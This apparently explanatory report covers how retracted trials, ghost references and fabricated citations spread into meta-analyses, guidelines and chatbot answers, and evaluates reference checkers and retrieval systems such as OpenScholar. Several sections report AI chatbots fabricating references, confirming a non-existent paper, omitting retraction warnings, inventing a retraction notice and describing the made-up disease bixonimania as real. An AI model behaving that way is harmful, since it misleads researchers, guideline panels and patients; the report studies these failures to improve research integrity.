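Systematic reviews often combine trial results in a meta-analysis, which is a weighted average. Guideline panels rely heavily on these averages, so one bad trial can seriously mislead them. Suppose three equally precise trials of a blood pressure drug find falls of 1, 2 and 9 mmHg compared with placebo, each with a standard error of 2. The average fall is 4 mmHg (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 6.3), and the drug seems to work. If the journal then retracts the third trial for fabricated data, the average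 of the other two is 1.5 mmHg (−1.3 to 4.3), which could easily be due to chance.

The 2025 VITALITY study, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, started with 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had used some of them in 4,095 meta-analyses. The researchers then recalculated the results without the retracted trials.

| Change after removing retracted trials | Share of results |
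|---|---|
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Size of the effect, by more than 50% | 15.7% |
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| A completely different conclusion, such as a change in both direction and significance | At least 3.9% |

*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that 157 guideline documents drew on 68 of the distorted reviews, and that only 5% of systematic reviews are corrected after a retraction. These figures show that distorted reviews reached guidelines, but not how many recommendations were wrong, because a panel that relied on a distorted review may have had other evidence for the same advice.

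Careful reviewers can't always stop false claims from spreading. CRESS, a French research centre for epidemiology and statistics, describes a study of 50 systematic reviews in leading general medical journals, each of which included at least one retracted study. Of these reviews, 74% were published before the retraction, when there was no notice to find.

Paper-mill articles spread the same way. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* reports that 299 of 200,000 articles (0.15%) were systematic reviews in the life sciences that used paper-mill articles as evidence. Most used only one, but one review used 13. The study seems to have counted only paper-mill articles that journals had already retracted, so the true share is probably higher.

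All these cases involve real papers with unreliable results. A paper in which an AI system invented the data could enter a meta-analysis in the same way, because a reviewer would find a real publication with numbers to extract. A fabricated reference has no paper to take numbers from, so it would have to spread through prose. A review might state that velorin, the imaginary blood pressure drug, prevents strokes, and cite the non-existent paper by Lindqvist and Okafor. A guideline author who trusted the review could then repeat the sentence without looking for the paper.

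Topaz's team warns of a danger to clinical guidelines, which it infers from the higher rate of fabricated references in reviews. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* explains what would follow if a guideline relied on a paper with fabricated references, but names no guideline that did and no patient who was harmed. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a better-known example of harm from a bad paper, Andrew Wakefield's retracted 1998 paper, which suggested a link between a childhood vaccine and autism. Unlike a fabricated reference, that paper existed, and people read and believed it.

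### Ghost references in scholarly indexes

The librarian Aaron Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, uses "ghost reference" for any citation to a work that does not exist, whether a person or a language model invented it. He argues that Google Scholar, the most widely used academic search engine, helps such references spread. The false paper about velorin could spread like this:

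1. A published article cites "Lindqvist and Okafor, *Velorin and stroke in older adults*, 2021". Google Scholar's software extracts the reference and looks for a matching document.
2. It finds none. Some indexes would ignore the reference, but Google Scholar may create an entry for the missing work, using the details in the citing article. Tay suspects that this happens only after several articles have cited it.
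3. A later author searches for velorin and finds the entry, with a title, authors, a year and a citation count. The entry has the label "CITATION" and no abstract, and usually no link to a text, but the author copies the reference anyway.
4. The new citation raises the count, and the work looks better established to the next author.

These entries have a legitimate purpose, because a work without a match may still be real. Tay's blog posts, for example, have such entries because scholars have cited them. The details can also spread to other systems, because some publishing platforms automatically link each reference to a library catalogue. A ghost reference then gets a catalogue page that looks like a normal record and has an option to order a copy.

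Tay investigated a ghost reference with 43 citations in Google Scholar. Its supposed authors were real and had written on similar subjects. Some of the articles citing it were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so he thinks human error probably produced at least some of the citations. But he adds that the citing articles came from very poor sources and that their dates might be wrong. Stronger evidence that the problem predates ChatGPT comes from Xu and colleagues, who found invalid references in conference papers from 2020, and from a 2003 estimate, cited by Tay, that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it. The rest probably copy the reference from someone else's list.

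Web search can also lead a chatbot to confirm a ghost reference. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT (GPT-5.2 Instant at the time) to find the paper with 43 citations, it answered that the paper existed and pointed to a web page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes found a social media post that exposed the reference as false, but its answers changed with the wording of the question.

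Tools that search only a curated database are safer. Tay notes that OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not seem to create entries for works they can't match. They may still match a ghost reference to a real paper with a similar title, which wrongly adds to that paper's citation count.

Tay doubts that models learn ghost references in training, because each one is such a tiny part of the text. Nobody seems to have tested this. Tay is probably right about references that appear only once or twice, but models recall much-cited works better than obscure ones, so they might also learn a ghost reference that enough authors copy.

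### False references in official reports

In May 2025 a commission led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, published the 73-page "Make America Healthy Again" report on the causes of chronic illness. Kennedy promoted it as "gold-standard" science with more than 500 citations. According to *Failures uncovered as US health secretary touted ‘gold-standard’ science in health report*, the news site NOTUS found that seven of the cited studies appeared not to exist. Those seven are at most 1.4% of the total, but readers of a government report have little reason to check its citations.

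A World Bank report on obesity in South Asia, published in March 2025, had a much higher rate. Muhammad Azam, a researcher in Lahore who has studied predatory journals, learned from a WhatsApp group that it cited publications he knew to be suspect. Retraction Watch's *World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references* (2025) describes what its staff found when they checked the reference list:

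| Type of source | Cited | Checked | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic articles | At least 148 | 148 | 14 do not exist |
| Reports, policy documents and news articles | 218 | 32 | At least 14 could not be found or verified |

About 9.5% of the academic references checked were fabricated, compared with Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 0.27% for biomedical papers in August 2025. The figure for the other documents is less certain because web pages move and disappear, and because 32 documents may not be typical of all 218.

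The World Bank withdrew the report for review and promised to republish it with a note on any corrections. The Bank did not answer a question about how it reviews such reports, and the four authors did not explain where the references came from. A language model is a likely source, but nobody has confirmed it. The report had only 133 downloads before the Bank removed it, which suggests that few people read it directly. Downloads are a poor measure of influence, though, because a single policy adviser can repeat a claim in another document.

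### Retracted papers in chatbot answers

When a journal retracts a paper, the paper usually stays online with a notice attached. Older copies without the notice also remain, as do the articles that cited the paper before the retraction. A model's training data may therefore include the original finding many times and the retraction only once. Checking that a cited paper exists won't reveal that it was retracted.

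Konradin Metze and colleagues tested whether 21 chatbots could identify the retracted papers in a list of 132 publications. The list included 50 retracted and 50 valid papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else. The remaining 32 were by other people named J. Boldt. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers on average. They also wrongly labelled almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's valid papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of his namesakes' papers. The difference suggests that the author's reputation partly influenced the chatbots' answers.

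When the team retested seven of the chatbots three months later, some answers were vaguer. The chatbots described a paper as "worth double-checking", for instance, which Metze considers useless in practice.

Models that can't search the web do worse at recognising retracted papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers. He chose papers that had attracted a lot of attention online and had been retracted before October 2023, so there was a good chance that the models' training data included news of the retractions. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of them, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%.

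All three models identified the same 14 papers as retracted. If their answers had been unrelated, the expected overlap would have been less than one paper, so the models must have retained some information about these retractions. But the reasons they gave were usually at least partly wrong. The prompt told them to answer from the title and abstract, which may also have limited how many retractions they identified. Many answers contained only the statement that the text showed no sign of a retraction.

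When given the full text of papers from eight journals, the models wrongly called a valid paper retracted in only 0.11% of their usable answers. In one of these cases, the model made up a complete retraction notice, with accusations of plagiarism and mathematical errors.

A model may not warn readers about a retraction when nobody asks. In a 2025 study, Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT to assess 217 papers that journals had retracted or that others had criticised as unreliable. They submitted each paper 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or other concerns.

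Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked about the findings of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. Each question began "Which study concludes that…" and ended with the paper's conclusion. The table shows how many of the 93 answers had each feature.

| Model | Used a retracted paper | Mentioned a retraction | Gave a fabricated reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 |
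| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

The first column counts answers that named a retracted paper, which was correct because the questions asked for those papers. The error was failing to warn that the paper had been retracted, which happened in 28 of the 74 answers from ChatGPT-4o and 37 of the 69 from Grok 3. DeepSeek-V3 mostly avoided retracted papers only because it made up other papers.

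Tools built for researchers did no better. Between June and September 2025, Labenbacher and colleagues tested the free versions of nine AI tools on 15 retracted papers, including ten of the most cited retracted papers. For each paper, the tools had to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarise the paper, state whether it had been retracted and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five tasks correctly for eight papers. Three research tools, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not get all five right for any paper.

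In the overviews and lists of articles, which come closest to ordinary use, Microsoft Copilot included the retracted paper without a warning in two of 15 cases and SciSpace in eight. A low number could also mean the tool did not find the paper. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest the research tools rely on databases that are slow to register retractions. If so, updating the databases regularly would help more than using a better language model.

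*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a simple score for comparing systems:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

If an answer has ten supporting citations and two of them cite retracted papers without a warning, R is 0.8. (If there are no supporting citations, the formula divides by 1 instead of 0.) Most systems would score close to 1 on ordinary questions because retracted papers are rare, so a useful test has to concentrate on subjects with many retractions. The studies above did that, but they tested models that are now old, so they don't show how often current models with web search omit such warnings.

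### The invented disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. They wanted to show students how information from the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. They published two blog posts and two preprints describing it as darkened skin around the eyes caused by blue light from screens.

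The abstract of *Bixonimania* (2024), one of the preprints, reads like that of an ordinary trial, with 50 participants, a control group and four weeks of exposure to blue light. A physicist might have noticed that the stated wavelengths, 500 to 700 nanometres, run from green to red, not blue. Other signs that the paper was fake required no expertise. The text stated that the entire paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. The lead author's name means "the Lying Loser", as Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

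Within weeks, chatbots were describing bixonimania, an invented disease, as real. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a 2026 report in *Nature*, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some of these answers responded to questions that named bixonimania, and others to questions about symptoms. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbot first suggested common problems such as conjunctivitis and allergies, then suggested bixonimania after ruling them out.

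Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around training data, but how quickly the false claims spread suggests that web search was at least partly responsible. Developers rarely retrain a model within weeks, whereas a chatbot with search can find a preprint soon after it appears. Filtering the training text would not stop a chatbot from finding a false preprint through search.

*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a journal article on 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes, then cited one of the preprints about the disease. Nobody has shown that Banchhor and colleagues got the reference from a chatbot. Osmanovic Thunström says that the peer-reviewed citation made chatbots treat the condition as better established, though she gives no before-and-after figures. The false claim had by then spread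 from a preprint to chatbots and a journal article, and chatbots could retrieve the article too.

The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the article in March 2026, after *Nature* asked about it. The retraction notice, *Retraction* (2026), says that the article contained three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and that the journal's staff had lost confidence in the work. The three researchers disagreed with the decision. The preprint stayed online until 10 April 2026, when the server replaced it with a withdrawal notice, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), *Withdrawn*.

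It is unclear whether the newest models would still present an invented disease as real. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that in March 2026 ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was probably made up, but described it as real a few days later. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information. Asking a current model about bixonimania would prove little, because the web is now full of articles about the hoax. NDTV reports that chatbots began to change their answers after Osmanovic Thunström wrote about the experiment. A fair test would ask each model repeatedly, with search on and off, about an invented disease that nobody had exposed yet.

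### When a false reference changes a conclusion

Most false references may do little harm to the papers that contain them. Topaz told Retraction Watch that many papers with only one or two false references contain "likely honest mistakes". He thinks a correction is more proportionate than a retraction when the references are incidental to the findings. The *Cureus* article is a plausible example, because its researchers examined their own 250 patients and deleting a sentence about bixonimania would not change those measurements.

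In the VITALITY study, removing a retracted trial that had supplied numbers to a meta-analysis left the statistical significance of the result unchanged 84% of the time. A false reference that supplies no numbers should usually have less effect.

But a false reference is also evidence of how the authors worked. One peer reviewer, commenting on Retraction Watch's article, argued that authors who cite a non-existent paper can't have read their sources, and said he doesn't trust anything else they write. The editor of *Cureus* seems to have reasoned similarly, since the retraction notice casts doubt on the whole article and not only the three references.

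Both views could be tested. Researchers could take a random sample of the 4,046 fabricated references that Topaz's team found, read the sentence around each one, and count how many support a claim the paper's conclusions depend on. To test the reviewer's suspicion, they could check the real references and data in the same papers for errors, and do the same for similar papers without false references. If the error rates are about the same, an incidental false reference is probably just a slip, but if the rates are much higher in the papers with false references, even a harmless-looking one is a useful warning of other errors.

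Harm to patients would be harder to establish. As in VITALITY, researchers would have to follow each claim into reviews and guidelines, and then ask whether the guideline panel would have given different advice without it. It would make sense to look for patients who had received the wrong treatment only if the advice would have been different.

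## Checking whether a cited work exists

A false reference cannot spread if someone looks it up and removes it before publication. Librarians do this by hand, but a journal that receives thousands of manuscripts needs software. Tay lists about a dozen such programs and notes that they all work in much the same way.

### The steps of a check

1. Split the reference into fields: authors, title, journal, year, DOI and PMID. If the manuscript is a PDF, the software first has to find the reference list and work out where each entry ends.
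2. If there is a DOI or PMID, retrieve its record and compare the details with those in the reference. If they agree, stop.
3. Otherwise, search for the title in several databases, such as PubMed, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and Crossref, which holds the records that publishers deposit when they register DOIs.
4. Score how closely each result resembles the reference, and keep the best one.
5. Accept the reference if the score is high, and mark it as unmatched if the score is low.
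6. Send everything in between to a language model or a person, together with the closest record.

Most of the difficulty lies in steps 4 and 5. Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CiteCheck*, describe a checker that compares titles by counting edits, the single-character changes that turn one title into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer title)

Omitting "initial experience" from the title of the urology paper in the homocysteine case removes 19 of its 97 characters, ignoring punctuation, so the similarity is 1 − 19/97, or 0.80. Sakai and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9, which would flag this harmless omission.

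Counting edits also ignores meaning. Shmatko and Esau, in *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*, point out that "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone" and "Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone" are titles of the same book, but changing one word of "The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo" gives the title of a different work. This is one reason to have a language model compare the doubtful cases.

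The choice of threshold can greatly change a study's results. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the audit of ten commercial models, scores each reference from 0 to 100. The title counts for 60 points, based on the share of words it has in common with the record, and the authors and year count for 20 each. The audit's hallucination rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 56.8% with a threshold of 80 and 22.8% with a threshold of 65. When a model with web search looked up 75 references that had scored between the two thresholds, it classified 71 as real. The lower threshold gives a much better estimate of how many references are fabricated, although 8 of 75 references below it were also real.

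### Three references, step by step

The table applies the steps and this scoring rule to three references. One cites the urology paper correctly, one cites it with mistakes, and one is the false reference from ChatGPT. "Homocysteine and bone density" is a made-up title that stands in for whatever real paper the search would find.

| | Real | Corrupted | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Grubb and others | Grubb and others | Kallajoki and others |
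| Title | Use of titanium staples during upper tract laparoscopic reconstructive surgery: initial experience | The same, without "initial experience" | Homocysteine and bone metabolism |
| Year | 2002 | 2004 | 2002 |
| PMID | 12352394 | One digit wrong | 12352394 |
| Record for the PMID | The right paper | Another paper, or none | The urology paper, which does not match |
| Best result of a title search | Not needed | The urology paper, 2002 | "Homocysteine and bone density", 2002, by other authors |
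| Points for title, authors and year | 60 + 20 + 20 = 100 | 50 + 20 + 0 = 70 | 36 + 0 + 20 = 56 |
| Outcome | Accepted | Doubtful | Unmatched |

The corrupted reference gets 50 points for its title because it keeps ten of the twelve words. Anyone who compares the reference with the record will see that the year and PMID are wrong and can correct them.

The fabricated reference scores 56 even though none of its authors are correct. If the search had found a 2002 paper called "Homocysteine and bone", the score would have been 65, enough to count as doubtful. Some checkers prevent this by setting a separate minimum score for authors, as Mobini and colleagues did.

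An unmatched reference still needs a search by hand. In *Testing Our Foundations*, a second reviewer searched for each work that the first could not find. The researchers called a reference hallucinated only if both searches failed and the reference contained details they could show to be false.

### Where the check fails

Many errors happen before the software searches for anything. Sakai and colleagues found that GROBID, a program that extracts references from PDFs, sometimes returned only about 10 references from a paper with 50, because it lost those on later pages. A checker cannot flag a reference it never received, so such a paper may look clean. Extraction can also get author lists wrong. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) found that a rule-based parser got 85.6% of author lists right, and that having a language model reread the same text raised this to 98.2%.

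Gaps in the databases cause false alarms. Bienz and colleagues found that the indexes they searched did not consistently include papers from USENIX, a major computing association. Their checker uses no AI and accepts only exact matches, which typically leaves five to ten references per paper to look up by hand. Books and government reports often have no DOI. A database may list a Chinese or Spanish article under its original title while the author cites a translated title. Khajavi and colleagues warn that their method may work less well in fields that are less well indexed.

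A false title can also come with a real identifier. One paper at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference, cited "AI for language learning: Conversational agents and personalized feedback". No such work exists, but the reference linked to a real paper about a language model called CANINE. A program that tests only whether links work would have accepted it. When the identifier is real but the titles differ, CiteCheck sends the case to a second language model.

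A publisher's software may add identifiers to a paper's references after acceptance. It may give a fabricated reference the DOI of a similar real paper, and the reference would then pass a careless check. It may also give a correct reference the wrong DOI, and the error would look like the authors' fault. Checking the submitted manuscript avoids both problems.

Searching the open web fills some of the gaps, but it can also turn up documents that do little to prove a cited work exists. For example, Bienz and colleagues found an unfinished paper on ResearchGate with the exact title of a false reference. The account that uploaded it has since added 40 similar papers.

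### Why most flags can be wrong

Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references in biomedical papers from August 2025 were false, or 270 in every 100,000. Suppose a checker catches 95% of false references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. For every 100,000 references, it would correctly flag about 257 false ones and wrongly flag about 997 of the 99,730 real ones, so only about one flag in five would be right.

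The table shows how the results for the same 100,000 references change if the checker wrongly flags more or fewer real references but still catches 95% of fabrications.

| Real references wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 257 | 100 | 72% |
| 1% | 257 | 997 | 20% |
| 5% | 257 | 4,987 | 5% |
| 30% | 257 | 29,919 | 0.9% |

A checker that caught every fabrication would add only 13 correct flags, so reducing false flags matters much more. The share of flags that are correct also depends on where the references come from. Zhao's team estimated that 2.2% of references were false in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. In those manuscripts, about two-thirds of the example checker's flags would be correct.

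When a list contains no fabricated references, every reference a checker flags is a false positive. Tay used a checker called Scholar Sidekick on 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two research tools that retrieve real papers. It flagged seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven were real. Some had no DOI, and one was missing a word from its title, so "Cite Unseen" became "Unseen".

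These numbers make automatic rejection a bad idea. If a manuscript has 50 references, all real, and the checker wrongly flags 1% of real references independently of one another, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. A journal that rejected every flagged manuscript would turn away a large share of its honest and careful authors. The checker is still very useful for deciding which references to look up. A person would search for about 1,254 references instead of 100,000 and miss only 13 of the 270 fabrications.

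Several flags in a paper are much stronger evidence of hallucinated references than a single flag. Sakai and colleagues checked each flagged paper by hand until they found a hallucinated reference or had looked up every flag.

| Flags in the paper | Papers | Papers with a hallucinated reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 4 | 28 | 17 | 61% |
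| 5 to 8 | 39 | 32 | 82% |
| 9 or more | 10 | 10 | 100% |

A conference that investigated only papers with three or more flags would have wasted less time but missed 199 of the 295 affected papers.

### Tests of current tools

In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr reviewed five free checkers. They checked 104 references from three documents by hand and found problems with 33, including wrong titles, wrong DOIs and works that nobody could trace.

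| Tool | Problems caught, of 33 | Real references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the real references. HalluCiteChecker flagged the fewest real references, at 28%. The ranking could easily change with other documents, since 26 of the 33 problems came from one of the three documents, but all five tools had false-flag rates far above the 1% in the example. Badalova and Mayr attribute the mistakes to poor extraction from PDFs, incomplete records and limited database coverage. They consider the tools useful for a first screening if a person checks whatever the tools flag. They also warn against using general detectors of AI-written text for this purpose, because those don't look up references.

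A company's own figures for its commercial checker can differ greatly from those of outside testers. Shmatko and Esau, writing for GPTZero, report that the company's checker caught 94.2% of 52 fake references and labelled 2 of 419 real ones as fake. Li and colleagues tested the checker and found that it caught 67% of 1,122 false references and wrongly flagged 37% of 1,001 real ones.

Part of the gap comes from what each team counted as false. Li and colleagues made their false references by altering one detail of a real one, such as the year. GPTZero's rules treat a wrong year as a minor issue, so the checker was bound to miss many of these. It also flagged many real references, which the difference in definitions doesn't explain. These false flags could have come from harmless variations, such as initials, an abbreviated journal name or "et al.", which appeared in about two-thirds of the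 real references in the test. They could also have come from errors in reading the references, since GPTZero had to read them all from PDFs. Li and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own checker, CiteTracer.

The effect of PDFs is clearer for the free tool Hallucinator. In the same test, it wrongly flagged 3% of real references supplied as structured data and 17% of those it had to extract from a PDF.

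CiteTracer caught almost every false reference in a test by its developers, Li and colleagues. It has a separate label for doubtful cases, such as an author cited as "Kate" but recorded as "Katherine", or page numbers that no database lists. Li and colleagues also ran it on 957 references that the organisers of two conferences had identified as fabricated. It flagged 929 and labelled the other 28 doubtful. But it also wrongly flagged 3.3% of real references supplied as structured data. At that rate, checking 100,000 references with 270 fabrications would produce about 3,300 false flags, and only about one flag in 13 would be correct.

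CiteCheck has a harder task because it must separate corrupted references from fabricated ones. Khajavi and colleagues collected 982 real physics references and left 356 unchanged. They had GPT-4o-mini alter details in another 300 and turn the remaining 326 into references to papers that do not exist. For each reference, CiteCheck retrieves the closest record, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores the match from 0 to 10. CiteCheck labels a reference correct if it scores 7.25 or more, fabricated if it scores below 1.25, and corrupted if it scores in between. The team chose these cut-offs using 190 of the references and tested them on the other 792.

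| Method | Right label |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 from memory | 70.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search and 27 worked examples | 83.2% |
| CiteCheck | 88.9% |

CiteCheck identified fabricated references almost perfectly. Most of its mistakes were in telling correct references from corrupted ones, where a difference could be an error or just another way of writing the same thing. Accuracy in real manuscripts could be quite different, because a single older model generated all the errors in the test references, 85% of the original references led to arXiv, which is unusually easy to search, and a third of the test references were fabricated.

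### Asking a model who wrote the work

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested a way to check whether a cited work exists without using a database. They asked a model in three separate sessions who had written the work, then had the same model rate how much the lists of names overlapped. The lists should agree if the model learned about the work in training, but they would probably contain different plausible names if it invented the title.

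One of their examples is "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". When they asked whether this paper existed, the answer was yes. When they asked who wrote it, two sessions produced lists with no names in common: Mark Braverman and three others in one, and Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in the other.

The team had GPT-4 suggest 1,000 titles on computing topics, and a web search found no match for 46.8% of them. A randomly chosen real title had a higher overlap score than a randomly chosen invented one about 88% of the time. Repeatedly asking GPT-4 whether the work existed distinguished real titles from invented ones just as well, but asking for the authors worked better with ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model.

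The method fails when an invented title resembles a famous one. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times named its authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. A model may also correctly identify a title as real but be unable to name its authors. Agrawal and colleagues call their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive" and accept that searching a publication index is more accurate.

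Nobody seems to have repeated the author question with newer models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* comes closest, but it repeated the request for references instead of the author question. It tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 but none of the strongest models of the time. References that a model gave in only one of three runs matched a database record 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave at least twice. When three or more models gave the same title, 95.6% of the titles matched.

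When a model repeatedly gives the same reference, that seems to be a good sign that the reference is real, at least with smaller models. But a writer who kept only the repeated references would discard many real ones, probably including a lot of less famous papers. A false reference might also pass this check if many authors had copied it and models had learned it from their papers.

### What a match leaves open

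A perfect match shows only that the work exists and that the reference describes it correctly. Tay found no fabricated references from Consensus or Undermind, but he warns that such tools can still cite a real paper for a claim it does not support. The only way to find that error is to check the claim against the paper.

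## Making models write better-supported text

Checking a finished text catches errors after a model has made them. Developers can prevent some of these errors by changing what the model reads, which parts of the text it writes itself, and what it is rewarded for in training.

### OpenScholar, from search to finished answer

The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit, built OpenScholar, a free system for answering scientific questions. *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models* (Asai, 2024) described an early version, and *Nature* published the study in 2026. A user might ask OpenScholar, for example, whether velorin, the imaginary blood pressure drug, prevents strokes.

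1. A search program looks through 45 million open-access papers, split into roughly 240 million passages, for those closest in meaning to the question.
2. A second program, the reranker, puts the most relevant passages first.
3. A language model drafts an answer that cites these passages.
4. The model criticises its own draft. It might note, for example, that the answer does not cover patients over 65.
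5. The software searches again to fill the gap, and the model revises the draft.
6. The cycle repeats until the draft meets set standards for factuality and citation accuracy.

The language model can be small. The team trained OpenScholar-8B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, on examples from the same cycle of drafting and criticism. The other components also work with larger models, such as GPT-4o.

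The team built ScholarQABench to test the system. It combines three existing sets of questions about single papers with nearly 3,000 new questions that require several papers. Most of the new questions concern biomedicine and neuroscience. Experts also wrote reference answers to 108 of the new questions, which took about an hour each.

One of its measures, citation F1, combines recall and precision. Recall is the percentage of statements that their citations support, and precision is the percentage of citations that are relevant to their statements. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a system with 50% precision and 80% recall scores about 62.

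On the computer science questions, GPT-4o's citation F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.1 out of 100 by itself and 39.5 with OpenScholar's search and feedback. If precision and recall were equal at the higher score, about 60% of statements would still lack full support from their citations.

*OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations* (Turner, 2026) gives the main published results. GPT-4o without retrieval fabricated 78% to 90% of its citations, and OpenScholar-8B beat it by 6.1% on correctness. Sixteen experts preferred OpenScholar-8B's answers to human-written ones 51% of the time, effectively a tie, and preferred answers from the GPT-4o version of OpenScholar 70% of the time. Experts in the early version's evaluation liked how comprehensive the answers were, so these preferences are weak evidence of whether each citation was right.

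Asai writes that the small model's citations are real "by construction", but she lists as a limitation that it can produce citations from memory, which may not exist. The system can also cite a paper that only mentions a method instead of the one that introduced it. It works less well in fields where most papers are behind a paywall. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* adds a problem that no citation check would catch. If three papers analyse the same 212 velorin patients, a summary that cites all three may seem to have three independent confirmations.

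### General models with search

GPT-4o is now obsolete, and Turner considers it an open question whether specialised systems still have an advantage. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent comparison using ScholarQA-CS2, which Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes as the successor to ScholarQABench's computer science questions. The last two systems in the table are specialised research tools from Ai2 and its partners.

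| System | Expected content covered | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 83.1 | 68.5 | 29.4 |
| GPT-5 with search | 92.3 | 67.8 | 45.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 91.5 | 77.4 | 43.1 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA, using Claude Sonnet | 88.1 | 92.4 | 81.2 |
| DR Tulu-8B | 92.4 | 90.5 | 71.6 |

GPT-5 covered as much of the expected content as the specialised tools but supported far fewer of its statements. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the OpenAI systems because they cite whole web pages. The testers had to download the text of those pages, and if their software could not read a page, the statements citing it would probably have counted as unsupported. Ai2 also helped develop both the test and the two tools that did best on it. Still, DR Tulu-8B's result is impressive for a model that costs about a fifth of a cent per question, compared with $1.80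 for OpenAI Deep Research.

Newer general models have improved, but it is unclear by how much. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports that in April GPT-5.5 narrowly led the best Claude model in literature understanding. The top scores in that category had risen only moderately since August 2025.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, found that almost every citation existed, but 15.9% of 4,649 real ones did not support the claims they were cited for. The automated judge read only titles and abstracts, so it may have rejected some citations whose support was in the full paper. Similarly, in HalluHard, search nearly eliminated faulty references but left many unsupported claims.

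### Copying references instead of writing them

Even with web search, models get many details of a reference wrong. In an April 2026 study, Rao and Callison-Burch asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for references in BibTeX, a standard file format. The table shows how often each detail was correct, as a percentage averaged over the three models.

| Detail | All papers | Popular papers | Papers from 2025–2026 |
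|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 91.1 | 97.3 | 79.8 |
| Year | 88.3 | 98.7 | 67.0 |
| Journal or conference | 87.6 | 97.4 | 67.0 |
| Volume | 83.3 | 89.8 | 57.2 |
| Title | 80.6 | 90.6 | 71.6 |
| Pages | 77.5 | 93.2 | 41.4 |
| DOI | 75.5 | 90.0 | 52.2 |
| Issue number | 72.0 | 74.1 | 59.3 |

The figure for authors comes from a lenient test that requires only the first author's surname to match. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname to match, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points. Only 50.9% of references were correct in every detail. Most errors were omissions, though, which are less likely to mislead a reader than a false DOI. Models left out 10.1% of the details and fabricated 1.8%.

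More searching did not guarantee better references. GPT-5 typically consulted 50 sources per reference and Gemini 3 Flash only 8, but Gemini was more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch think models often find the right paper and then write its details from memory. They could not confirm this, because the search tools do not show where each detail came from.

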